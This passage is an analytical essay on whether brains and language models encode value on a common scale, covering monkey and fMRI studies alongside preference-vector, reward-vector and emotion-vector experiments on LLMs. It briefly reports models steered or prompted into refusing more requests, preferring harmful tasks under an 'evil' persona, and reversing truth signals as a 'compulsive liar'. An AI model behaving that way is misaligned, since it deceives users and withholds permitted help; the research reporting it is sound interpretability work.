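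Range adaptation creates its own problem, which Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* with a brain that chooses by comparing the raw firing rates of cells for juice A and juice B. If A ranges up to 2 drops and B up to 5, one drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half the maximum rate, so the animal should be indifferent between them. Raising the limit for B to 10 drops should make one drop of A equivalent to 5 drops of B. An experimenter could therefore create any exchange rate in such a brain just by changing the amounts on offer.

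Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice offered to monkeys between two blocks of trials. If nothing corrected for the value cells' adaptation to the range, the relative value of the juices should have changed by a factor of two. Across 220 sessions, the ratio of the relative values in the two blocks averaged 1.006, indistinguishable from no change. They infer that later stages of the decision circuit correct for the range, perhaps by adjusting the strength of the connections from the value cells.

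Offer value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) adapt to the recent range of offers of the juice they encode, so 15 spikes per second from an apple juice cell and 15 from a grape juice cell can stand for different values. The monkey's steady exchange rate between juices shows that something in its brain converts between them. But the cells' firing rates are not in a common unit, which weakens the claim that the OFC contains a common currency. A scientist who reads those rates needs to know the recent range of offers for each juice.

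Other recordings show both menu-dependent and menu-independent signals. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many OFC neurons encoded the difference between the two values once the second appeared. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* found that early responses to an item in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, varied with the menu. Later responses, just before the reward, appeared to vary too, but when the researchers separated trials by the animal's choice, the value signal for unchosen items stayed the same across menus. A neuron can therefore appear to encode relative value because its activity reflects both value and choice.

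### Two small drinks and one larger one

Hayden and Niv also raise the possibility that the neurons encode what an outcome is rather than how much it is worth. Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues separated the two in a 2013 experiment, and by Hayden and Niv's account, OFC activity correlated with the outcome's identity rather than its value. *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* describes a related view, in which the OFC gives the animal access to the features of an expected outcome, and the animal works out a value from them when it needs one.

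When an experiment has few options, a neuron that encodes a reward's identity can easily appear to encode its value. Suppose a neuron responds to three rewards at three random rates. Of the six possible orders, one matches the order of value and one reverses it, so a third of such neurons would seem to follow value. With four rewards, the share drops to 2 in 24, or about 8%. The juice experiment is less open to this objection because the same cell responds in proportion to several amounts of one juice.

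Rich and Wallis's decoding experiment is more open to this criticism because it used only four levels of reward (0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30 ml in the juice version). To test this case, Hayden and Niv propose showing the monkey two pictures that each promise 0.05 ml and comparing its OFC activity with the response to one picture that promises 0.10 ml. If the neurons encode value on a common scale, the activity should be similar. As of 2021, they knew of no experiment that had tried this.

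The table shows the test applied to invented firing rates. In the value code, one neuron fires more as value rises and the other fires less. In the identity code, each neuron responds to one of the four pictures.

| On the screen | Value code (2 neurons) | Identity code (4 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.05 ml picture | 15, 35 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| One 0.10 ml picture | 20, 30 | 0, 10, 0, 0 |
| One 0.18 ml picture | 28, 22 | 0, 0, 10, 0 |
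| One 0.30 ml picture | 40, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Two 0.05 ml pictures | 20, 30 | 10, 0, 0, 0 or 20, 0, 0, 0 |

The value code passes because two small drinks produce the same pattern as the larger one. The identity code fails because two copies of the first picture would not make the second neuron fire, whether they double the first neuron's rate or leave it unchanged.

A decoder could fail to reveal this failure. If it multiplies the four identity neurons' rates by 0.005, 0.010, 0.018 and 0.030, it produces the correct amount for each picture on its own. If the first neuron doubles its rate for two pictures, the decoder produces 20 × 0.005 = 0.10, which is also correct. So the experimenter has to compare the patterns of activity as well as the decoded values.

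The test does not depend on how value grows with amount. Even if 0.10 ml is worth less than twice as much as 0.05 ml to a monkey, the monkey receives 0.10 ml in both cases, so the two offers should be worth the same.

A failed test would still be hard to interpret. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, showed monkeys two reward pictures at once and found that the OFC mostly encoded the value of the picture that promised more reward. A region that works like this might respond to two equal pictures as if there were only one, even if it puts all options shown alone on a common scale. A pass would be ambiguous too, because neurons that encode the expected volume of juice would also respond alike to both offers. Bundles of different goods, like the milkshakes, avoid this second problem because bundles of equal value differ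 in their physical contents.

### Goods that have no common measure

A different objection starts from choices that people find hard. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a university choosing between two job candidates, one with a better research record and the other with better teaching scores. The university can rank them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that no higher scale of "academic quality" determines how much teaching makes up for a given amount of research. They call research and teaching "covering values", which allow comparisons in a particular context, but deny that any covering value applies to every choice.

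Without exchange rates between covering values, a chooser has only rankings to work with, and rankings can produce circles. Walasek and Brown give the example of three apartments that differ in three ways:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | best | worst | middle |
| Apartment 2 | middle | best | worst |
| Apartment 3 | worst | middle | best |

Suppose apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who picks whichever apartment wins on most attributes will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. This cycle is impossible if they choose by each apartment's value on a common scale. Someone who chooses by ranking the apartments on each attribute can also reverse a preference between two of them when a third leaves the market.

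Walasek and Brown reply that a signal in the brain scans could show how well an option serves whichever covering value matters at the time. They add that some shortcuts lead to choices like those of someone who maximises value, so brain activity could correlate with a value that the person using the shortcut never computed. For example, a person might look only at the feature on which the options vary most. Critics answer that this shortcut cannot handle goods that have no features in common.

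Preference reversals and circular preferences are real, but they don't rule out a common scale. As Sripada argues, shifting attention could produce reversals even if a common scale exists. The animal data are also hard to explain with rankings alone. A monkey that reliably treats one drop of grape juice as worth three drops of water is trading one feature against another at a stable rate. Walasek and Brown could say that both drinks serve thirst and so share a covering value, but that works less well for monkeys that trade juice for pictures. The evidence supports a common scale for practised choices between a few goods, but much less clearly for choosing a career or home.

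### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers have started to ask the same question about language models, which can choose among a far wider range of options than monkeys can. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They ask a model which option it prefers in each of many pairs, then fit a number to each option so that the numbers best account for the choices.

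The statistical model behind this dates from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each option as a random quantity with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks option i over option j is

P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If every σ is 1 and A's average utility is one unit above B's, the model should pick A 76% of the time. If B is also one unit above C, it should pick A over C 92% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

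This procedure assumes much of what the common-currency hypothesis claims. Each option gets a single number that does not depend on the alternative, so the fitted averages are transitive and menu-independent by construction. A model that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would still get utilities, but they would predict its choices badly. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the predictions, so it makes no sense to say that one task has twice the utility of another.

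### A preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such utilities inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They used 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each model chose which of two tasks to carry out, and the researchers used these choices to fit a utility to every task. They then showed the model each task by itself, recorded its hidden state just after the end of the request, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from that state. They call the probe's weights the "preference vector". They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

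On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. In a harder test, the researchers sorted tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. They calculated these correlations across all the topics together, so a probe that ranked mathematics problems correctly among themselves but placed them all too high would have scored worse.

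A probe might predict utility by recognising what a task is about, since both models tend to avoid harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. The probes on the models' own hidden states did better, and their advantage grew on unseen topics. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the encoder probe was trained on the same utilities and could have learned some evaluation as well as content.

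The researchers next changed what a model prefers while keeping the task fixed, much as satiety changes the value of juice. They instructed Gemma to play a cruel character and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topics. Each task came with a prewritten response that carried it out. The harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the model's default character, but 1.15 points higher under the "evil" persona. The encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01 points without changing sign, so the text of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma when the researchers read the hidden state after the response. In Qwen, and in both models when the hidden state was read after the user's request, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

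In both models, the probe tracked how smaller changes to the prompt affected the model's choices. For example, when the prompt said that the model adored or hated cheese, the shift in the probe's reading for tasks about cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with the shift in the model's choices.

The default persona's probe also predicted the preferences of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with the default's (−0.15), yet the default's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the default persona's preferences would have produced a negative one. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's activity, the probe predicted preferences better than would be expected from the similarity between the two personas' preferences.

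Each probe still leaned towards the persona it came from. When the researchers made Qwen sadistic by retraining its weights instead of prompting it, the probes failed to transfer, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The personas a model adopts when prompted seem to share part of a scale, but changing its weights can apparently produce a different scale.

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks. The average readings differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When Gemma was prompted to be a compulsive liar, the order reversed. The result fits two interpretations. The model may prefer to say what suits its character, and the vector may track this preference. Or the vector may track something like agreement or correctness, which usually goes along with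 preference.

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues presented Gemma with two tasks, adding the vector to the hidden states for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. As they increased the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the typical size of a hidden state, the probability that Gemma chose the first of these tasks rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but a change this large is unlikely to depend on the exact endpoints.

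The preference vector can push Gemma's choices almost all the way in either direction, but Gemma does not need it to choose. When the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's hidden states, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, and removing a random direction changed more choices than that. In a small trial with Qwen, steering moved the probability by only 0.06, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's.

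### Which parts of a common scale did they find?

The results on unseen topics are the best evidence that Gemma and Qwen value different kinds of tasks on a shared scale. Another analysis supports this for Gemma. After the researchers removed the preference vector, a newly trained probe predicted utilities nearly as well on familiar topics but failed on unseen ones. Several directions carry information about particular kinds of tasks, and one carries most of what they have in common. This resembles the brain scans in which separate regions responded to food and money and a shared region responded to both. The probe's single-number output is not further evidence of a shared scale, since every probe of this type outputs a single number.

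The experiments did not test menu independence, because the probe read each task alone, with no menu present. The closest check was to refit the utilities five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks. The new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.93 or higher, but refitting changed only which choices were used in the calculation, not the pairs shown to the model. A test like that of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad would show the model task B next to task A and then next to task C, and compare the probe's readings for B. A test for range adaptation would also need several choices in one long prompt, because a model that gets each pair in a fresh conversation has no record of earlier offers.

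Gilg and colleagues also did not test additivity, since none of their options combined two tasks from the pool. Following the milkshake experiment, researchers could ask the model to choose between single tasks and pairs of tasks, find a single task and a pair that it chooses equally often when offered both, and check whether the probe gives both the same reading. The arbitrary zero of the utility scale would not affect this test, because the test requires only that the two options have equal utility. It would also be a harder test for a probe that relies on topic, since a pair such as a poem and a tax question could have the same utility as a single task on a different topic.

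## Does the signal carry value, or only importance?

Most of the brain experiments described so far used only good outcomes, such as juice, snacks and money. A large reward is worth more than a small one, but it is also more salient, meaning more important or attention-grabbing. An animal looks at it sooner, becomes more alert and works harder to get it. Bad outcomes can be salient too, but when every outcome is good, value and salience rise together, so a neuron that follows one will appear to follow the other.

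### What losses add to an experiment

Suppose an experiment has three outcomes, worth +1, +5 and +10, and the salience of each is its value without the sign. Value and salience are then identical, so their correlation is 1. Adding outcomes worth −1, −5 and −10 brings the correlation to 0, because every salience now occurs once with a positive value and once with a negative one. The table shows invented firing rates for three cells in this larger experiment.

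| Outcome | Value cell | Salience cell | Gain cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| +5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| +1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| −1 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| −5 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| −10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The three cells respond identically in the top half of the table and differ only in their responses to losses. A single correlation across all six outcomes can still mislead, because the gain cell's firing has a correlation of 0.87 with value even though the cell responds the same way to small and large losses. The experimenter therefore has to look at gains and losses separately. As outcomes improve from −10 to −1, a value cell fires more, a salience cell fires less, and a gain cell's firing does not change.

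The losses also have to be large enough to separate value from salience. If the outcomes are −3, −2, −1, +1, +5 and +10, the correlation between the two is still 0.88. This is a practical problem in animal experiments, where a typical penalty is a few seconds of waiting and the reward is juice for a thirsty monkey.

### The dispute over the parietal cortex

The parietal signals that helped to start neuroeconomics came from an experiment that used only gains. In *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), an area that researchers believed turned visual signals into commands for eye movements. Each LIP neuron responds most to one part of the visual field. Platt and Glimcher placed one small light in that part and another outside it. A central light then changed colour to show the monkey which of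 the two to look at for juice. Every hundred trials or so, they changed how much juice each movement earned.

One neuron fired more when the reward for looking at the light in its part of the visual field was 0.26 ml of juice than when it was 0.09 ml, although the lights and the eye movement were the same. Of 40 neurons, 62.5% carried information about the amount of juice during at least one of six time windows. That percentage overstates the evidence, because a neuron with no such information would have about a 26% chance of passing a 5% test in at least one of six independent windows. But in each of the three earliest windows, between 27.5% and 40% of the neurons passed, far more than the 5% expected by chance.

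In another version, the monkeys could choose either light. Platt and Glimcher estimated the value of each movement from the rewards it had earned over the last ten trials, and 56% of 36 neurons followed this estimate at some point in the trial.

They also considered whether the neurons were responding to attention. They rejected this explanation partly because, in an earlier experiment, LIP neurons responded no more to a distracting light that the monkey had to monitor than to one it could ignore. Their second argument was that the value signal in the free-choice version appeared before the two lights came on, when the monkey was looking at the central light in darkness. This argument is weaker because the lights stayed in the same places throughout a session, so a monkey could attend to the more profitable place before anything appeared there.

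In 2004 John Maunsell, a neuroscientist who studied attention, raised the objection in general form. Experimenters who study attention usually get an animal to attend to something by rewarding it for doing so. Those who study reward make one option more rewarding, and the animal attends to it. Both groups were using much the same method, but one described its results as effects of attention and the other as effects of reward.

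In the same year, Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson published a way to tell the explanations apart. A cue showed the monkey how much juice it would get for performing correctly and how long a penalty it would face for failing. A large reward and a large penalty both give the monkey a reason to try hard, but the prospect of a large penalty makes its situation worse. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired more for both large rewards and large penalties, as a motivation signal should. OFC neurons also fired more for large rewards, but they fired less for large penalties, as a value signal should.

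Olson and Marvin Leathers then used penalties to test LIP neurons. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the animals chose between pictures that stood for a big reward, a small reward, a big penalty or a small penalty, and their choices followed value. But Leathers and Olson (2012) found that the neurons' firing did not follow value, since they fired strongly for a large penalty as well as a large reward.

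Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, used the same task to compare 67 neurons in LIP with 50 in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. The amygdala neurons fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties. A lack of sufficiently bad penalties therefore does not explain the LIP result, since the animals avoided the penalties and the amygdala responded to them as negative.

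In a 2013 reply, Platt and Glimcher, with William Newsome and two other colleagues, objected that Leathers and Olson had drawn a conclusion about the whole decision from a brief period just after the pictures appeared. They also noted that the recordings lacked some features of later LIP activity that many labs had found, which raised doubts about whether the neurons were typical.

A second experiment in Leathers's dissertation bears on the early period. The cues for large and small rewards were blended images that looked almost identical, so a large-reward cue could not attract attention automatically. The monkeys still chose well. The early reward signal in LIP disappeared. A later one was weak, and no more individual neurons showed a reward effect than would be expected by chance. In the amygdala, significant numbers of neurons still signalled the size of the reward.

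Platt and Glimcher also used lights that looked alike, yet they found an early signal. This may be because the profitable light stayed in one place for a whole block of trials, so the monkeys could attend to that place in advance. If so, both results are consistent with LIP tracking where it is worth looking. Or the laboratories may have recorded from different kinds of cell. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* (2022) notes growing evidence that LIP has subdivisions with different functions, and describes separate lines of research showing that LIP neurons respond to reward and to visual salience.

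The early LIP response is therefore poor evidence of value, and the later activity is still disputed. The evidence from the OFC is stronger. It includes Roesch and Olson's result with penalties and a direct test of attention by Zhang and colleagues, who showed monkeys two reward pictures at once and cued them to watch one for a change in brightness. The monkeys' behaviour and activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex showed that they attended to the correct place, but OFC activity followed the more rewarding picture whether or not the monkey was attending to it. This separates value from the direction of attention but not from salience, because both pictures promised juice and the more valuable one was also the more salient.

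### Disliked food and lost money

Human volunteers can rate outcomes from bad to good, which makes it easier to run experiments with both good and bad outcomes. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an experiment in which Litt and colleagues (2011) showed people foods ranging from highly disliked to highly liked. For each food, people used a four-point scale starting at "Strong No" to say whether they would eat it after the scan. Activity in the medial OFC rose steadily from disliked to liked foods. The insula (a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain), the dorsal anterior cingulate and the supplementary motor area responded more to foods at either extreme. The ventral striatum showed both patterns.

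A scan cannot show whether a mixed response comes from cells that each combine value and salience or from two separate sets of cells. Jeffrey Cooper and Brian Knutson (2008) found that the balance also depends on the task. They had people anticipate certain or uncertain gains and losses of money. When the outcome was certain, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose for gains and fell for losses. When it was uncertain, activity rose for both. The nucleus accumbens would therefore have looked like a value region in an experiment with only certain outcomes and a salience region in one with only uncertain outcomes. A mixture is less surprising given that this area receives input from dopamine neurons, some of which also respond to important events whether they are good or bad.

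Researchers can also include value and salience in the same regression, so that each has to explain activity that the other does not. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) did this with people's ratings of how pleasant they found cues for rewards and punishments. Value was the rating itself, and salience was the square of its distance from a neutral rating of 5. Cues rated 8 and 2 therefore differ in value but both have a salience of 9, while a cue rated 6 has a salience of 1. Value signals remained in the OFC on both sides of the brain and in the left posterior parietal cortex. The method depends on people giving ratings on both sides of 5, because if someone rated every cue above 5, value and salience would again rise together.

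The parietal result supports Platt and Glimcher more than Leathers and Olson, and an earlier experiment suggests how both could be right. In *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, Thorsten Kahnt and colleagues (2014) had people predict pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. They decoded value and salience from the pattern of activity across many points in the scan, rather than testing whether each point became more active. A pattern can carry information even when the average stays flat, for example if half the points rise with value and half fall. They found value in the upper part of the posterior parietal cortex and salience in the lower part.

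They also found that OFC patterns for pleasant outcomes resembled those for unpleasant outcomes of corresponding value, as if the two lay on one scale. The gain cell in the table above would fail this comparison because its firing contains no information about the size of a loss.

Combining separate experiments can make the same distinction. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. For each study, they marked every point in the brain within 10 mm of a reported effect, then calculated the percentage of studies in which they had marked each point. They analysed studies in which activity rose with value separately from those in which it fell. They also excluded results from regions that researchers had selected in advance, because including them would make those regions look more consistent than they are.

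In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum, most reported effects were positive. In the anterior insula, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and other parts of the striatum, both positive and negative effects were more common than expected by chance. Bartra and colleagues suggest that these regions have a U-shaped response, highest for very good and very bad outcomes. The salience cell in the table shows how such a response could produce both kinds of effect. As value rises, its firing would increase from 21 to 30 in an experiment with gains from +1 to +10, but decrease from 30 to 21 in one with losses from −10 to −1.

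A mixture of positive and negative effects is only indirect evidence of a U shape. A region could also produce that mixture if some of its cells fire more as value rises and others fire less, with the balance between them varying by task. And if most experiments use rewards, a pure salience region will show mostly positive effects. The contrast between regions makes the analysis persuasive. The same body of research found many negative effects in the insula but few in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the choice of experiments alone does not explain the difference.

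### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

A language model could represent importance separately from value, even though it has no eyes to turn towards a large reward. Victories and catastrophes both change what text is likely to come next, and a hidden state might mark both as important. A researcher who compared victories only with uneventful passages could mistake that signal for value.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, used rewards and punishments to train language models to move through a maze of emoji. Moving onto a triangular ruler brought a reward, moving onto a card index brought a punishment, and moving onto a receipt brought neither. The researchers chose these emoji because they have little emotional meaning. They then averaged the models' hidden states for moves onto each kind of tile and subtracted some averages from others to get a "reward vector"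 and a "punishment vector".

The reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. That seems to rule out salience, since a signal of importance should push reward and punishment in the same direction. But the strength of this evidence depends on how the vectors were calculated. To get the reward vector, Han and colleagues subtracted the average of the punished and neutral states from the rewarded state. If they had subtracted only the punished state, and done the reverse for the punishment vector, the two vectors would have been exact opposites regardless of what the model represented. Including the neutral state reduces this built-in opposition but doesn't eliminate it.

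Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, with the neutral tile at (0, 0), the rewarded tile at (1, 0) and the punished tile at (0, 1). Relative to the neutral tile, reward changes only the first number and punishment changes only the second. The reward vector is the rewarded tile's state minus the average of the other two, which is (1, −0.5). The punishment vector, calculated the same way, is (−0.5, 1). The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Here it is −0.8, so two unrelated changes look nearly opposite, because each vector subtracts half of the other change.

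| How reward and punishment change the hidden state, compared with neutral | Cosine when subtracting the average of the other two tiles | Cosine when subtracting the neutral tile only |
|---|---|---|
| In the same way (pure salience) | 1 | 1 |
| In unrelated ways of equal size | −0.8 | 0 |
| In opposite ways (pure value) | −1 | −1 |

Pure salience cannot explain the result under either method, but the original subtraction is worse at ruling out a mixture of salience and value. If reward and punishment share a salience change as large as the value change that separates them, the cosine is again −0.8. When Han and colleagues subtracted only the neutral tile, the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. This is much better evidence, because any quirk of the neutral tile would now enter both vectors with the same sign and make them look more alike.

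The neutral state lay between the rewarded and punished states, but off the line that joins them. A pure value signal would put it on the line. This offset means that rewarded and punished moves have something in common that neutral moves lack. That could be importance, though anything else that distinguishes the neutral tile would have the same effect.

Other experiments tested the vectors outside the maze. Adding the punishment vector to a model's hidden states made the model describe itself more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and keep going back over its own work. It also made words about failure and impossibility more likely. The reward vector had the opposite effects, but this is not independent evidence, because the two vectors are nearly opposite and adding one is almost the same as subtracting the other. The content of the effects is more informative, because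 a signal of importance alone would give no particular reason to expect more negative self-descriptions.

The essay *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* calls the maze only "(mostly)" neutral in meaning, and a ruler emoji might suggest accuracy. To check whether such meanings explained the effects, Han and colleagues swapped the emoji that brought reward and punishment, and found the same effects. This shows that the vectors do not depend on what the emoji mean, but it does not test whether they track only salience, since both emoji have important consequences before and after the swap.

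The vectors also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A model tends to be more confident when it is right, so the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared right and wrong ones within each group. The reward vector still responded more to correct answers and the punishment vector more to incorrect ones. Grouping removes most of the effect of confidence, although within a group the model could still be slightly more confident in its correct answers.

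Steering with the vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that reward training used an existing representation of how well things are going relative to the system's goals, which they call functional welfare. Training the models on examples of good moves, without reinforcement learning, had largely the same effects, so the representation does not depend on a reward signal.

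Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *The Value Axis*. They put invented reinforcement learning records in Qwen3-8B's prompt and looked for a direction that tracks how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed, which is close to state value. The direction separated confident from unconfident answers and correct code from corrupted code. Pushing the model towards high value made it less likely to correct itself.

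Neither set of comparisons shows that the signal is graded. The maze had one kind of reward and one kind of punishment, and an answer or a piece of code was either right or wrong. A signal that registers only "good" or "bad" would separate reward from punishment and right from wrong. Across the six outcomes in the first table, such a signal would have a correlation of 0.82 with value and zero with salience, but it could not help a model choose between a gain of 1 and a gain of 10.

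### Bliss, hostility and panic

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how intense or agitated they are). Fear and excitement are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Sadness and fear are both unpleasant but differ in arousal. If a language model represents emotions, researchers therefore have another way to separate value from something like salience.

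Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 stories per emotion, each with a character who felt that emotion, and averaged its hidden states over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions. This removes whatever the emotional stories all have in common, including any general signal that something emotional is happening, but keeps differences in arousal between emotions.

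To connect these vectors with preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that evoked the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that evoked the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

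The researchers next added an emotion vector to the hidden states for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity 212 points ahead of another wins about 77% of the time, and one 303 points behind wins about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more positively with the original scores tended to raise scores more when added (r = 0.85).

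Bliss and hostility differ in valence, but hostility is also more agitated, so a model that preferred calm activities could produce the same pair of results. Pairs matched for arousal, such as excitement and fear, avoid this problem. The vectors' effects on word choice provide one such comparison. The "afraid" vector made "panic" more likely and the word fragment "enthusi" less likely. Valence explains this difference but arousal doesn't, because panic and enthusiasm are both high-arousal states and a vector for arousal alone should have made both more likely. The "sad" vector also suppressed words such as "excitement", but either valence or arousal could explain that, because sadness is a less agitated emotion.

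In another test, the researchers changed a single number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller the user said they had taken. The emotion vectors responded to the change, so they depend on what the number means and not only on the surrounding words. But a larger overdose is both worse and more important, so this test, which uses only losses, can't distinguish value from importance any better than a test that uses only gains.

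The vectors also tracked whichever emotion was relevant at each point in the text, including the emotions of other people in the conversation, rather than persistently tracking one character. A vector could therefore separate good from bad without representing what is good or bad for the model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a related doubt about a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and proposes a test of whether the vectors reflect emotions or the kinds of situation in which those emotions occur.

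*The Pain Axis* (Berg, 2026) found a difference of this sort in 25 open-weight models. Berg extracted a "pain" direction by comparing painful situations with control texts about fear, sadness, arousal and other conditions. This direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering, while the directions for fear and negative emotion responded to the user's suffering but not to harm aimed at the model. The pain direction was also almost at right angles to both fear and general negative valence. This seems to count against a single scale from bad to good, since pain should lie near the bottom of one, but here too the subtraction can affect the geometry. If the control texts are as negative as the painful ones, subtracting them removes the shared negativity, and what remains will be nearly unrelated to it.

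### A signed test for a network

A good test needs gains and losses of several sizes. The utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices have an arbitrary zero, so a utility of −2 is not necessarily a loss. One way to find the neutral point is to offer the model a choice between a fixed benefit and the same benefit plus outcome X. X is neutral if the model chooses each option half the time, a gain if it chooses the option with X more often, and a loss if it chooses that option less often. The researcher can then select gains and losses that shift the model's choices by similar amounts.

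The way the researcher trains the probe also matters. Suppose one unit in a network outputs 1, 5 and 10 for the three gains and 0 for every loss, and another outputs 1, 5 and 10 for the three losses and 0 for every gain. A linear probe trained on all six outcomes can recover value perfectly by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's, and another can recover salience perfectly by adding them. Neither result shows that the network itself puts gains and losses on one scale. This problem applies to any probe trained across the whole range of utilities, including the one behind the preference vector.

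Training the probe on gains alone and testing it on losses avoids this. With the two units just described, the probe would learn to read only the first and would give the same output for every loss. The probe should rank a loss of 1 above a loss of 10 if the network has a single value signal, and below it if the probe has learned salience. Kahnt and colleagues made a similar comparison in the OFC.

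The researcher should also switch an outcome between good and bad for the model without changing its description. In a game between Red and Blue, "Red gains 10 points" is good news when the model plays Red and bad news when it plays Blue. A value signal should change sign with the model's role, while a salience signal should stay about the same. A signal for what is good for Red would not change either, so the experiment also needs "Blue gains 10 points". A salience signal is high for both sentences, but a signal for what is good for Red is high only for the first.

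Value and salience should also respond differently to steering. Adding a value vector to an option should make the model more likely to choose it, whether or not the option was attractive to begin with. Making an option more salient should strengthen the existing preference, so that the model chooses good options more often and bad ones less often. Across equal numbers of good and bad options, these effects of salience would roughly cancel. The average rise of 212 points that Sofroniew and colleagues found with the "blissful" vector is therefore hard to attribute to salience alone. Separate averages for the activities the model initially liked and disliked would show whether salience contributes.

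## What do dopamine neurons report?

The cells described so far seem to track how much something is worth, or at least how much it matters. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, by contrast, hardly change their firing when a monkey receives juice that it fully expected, even though the monkey still wants the juice. A researcher who looked for value in their activity at that moment would conclude that the juice was worth nothing.

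Dopamine neurons are usually thought to carry a reward prediction error, which is zero when a reward is exactly as good as expected. Since 2020, several laboratories have argued that different dopamine neurons measure this error against different expectations, which together describe the range of possible rewards. If so, a decoder built to find a single value will miss much of what the cells represent.

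### Three responses to a drop of juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of monkeys' dopamine neurons with the predictions of temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey learned over several days to earn a drop of juice by reaching for a lever when a small light came on. The table shows the neurons' responses and the errors the theory predicts if the juice is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9.

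| Situation | Typical firing | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Burst after the juice | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| After training, light then juice | Burst after the light, no response to the juice | At the light, 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9; at the juice, 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| After training, light but no juice | Burst after the light, pause when the juice was due | At the light, 9; when the juice was due, 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

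The light still produces a prediction error after long training because the monkey cannot predict when it will come on. Each time it does, the expected reward rises from almost zero.

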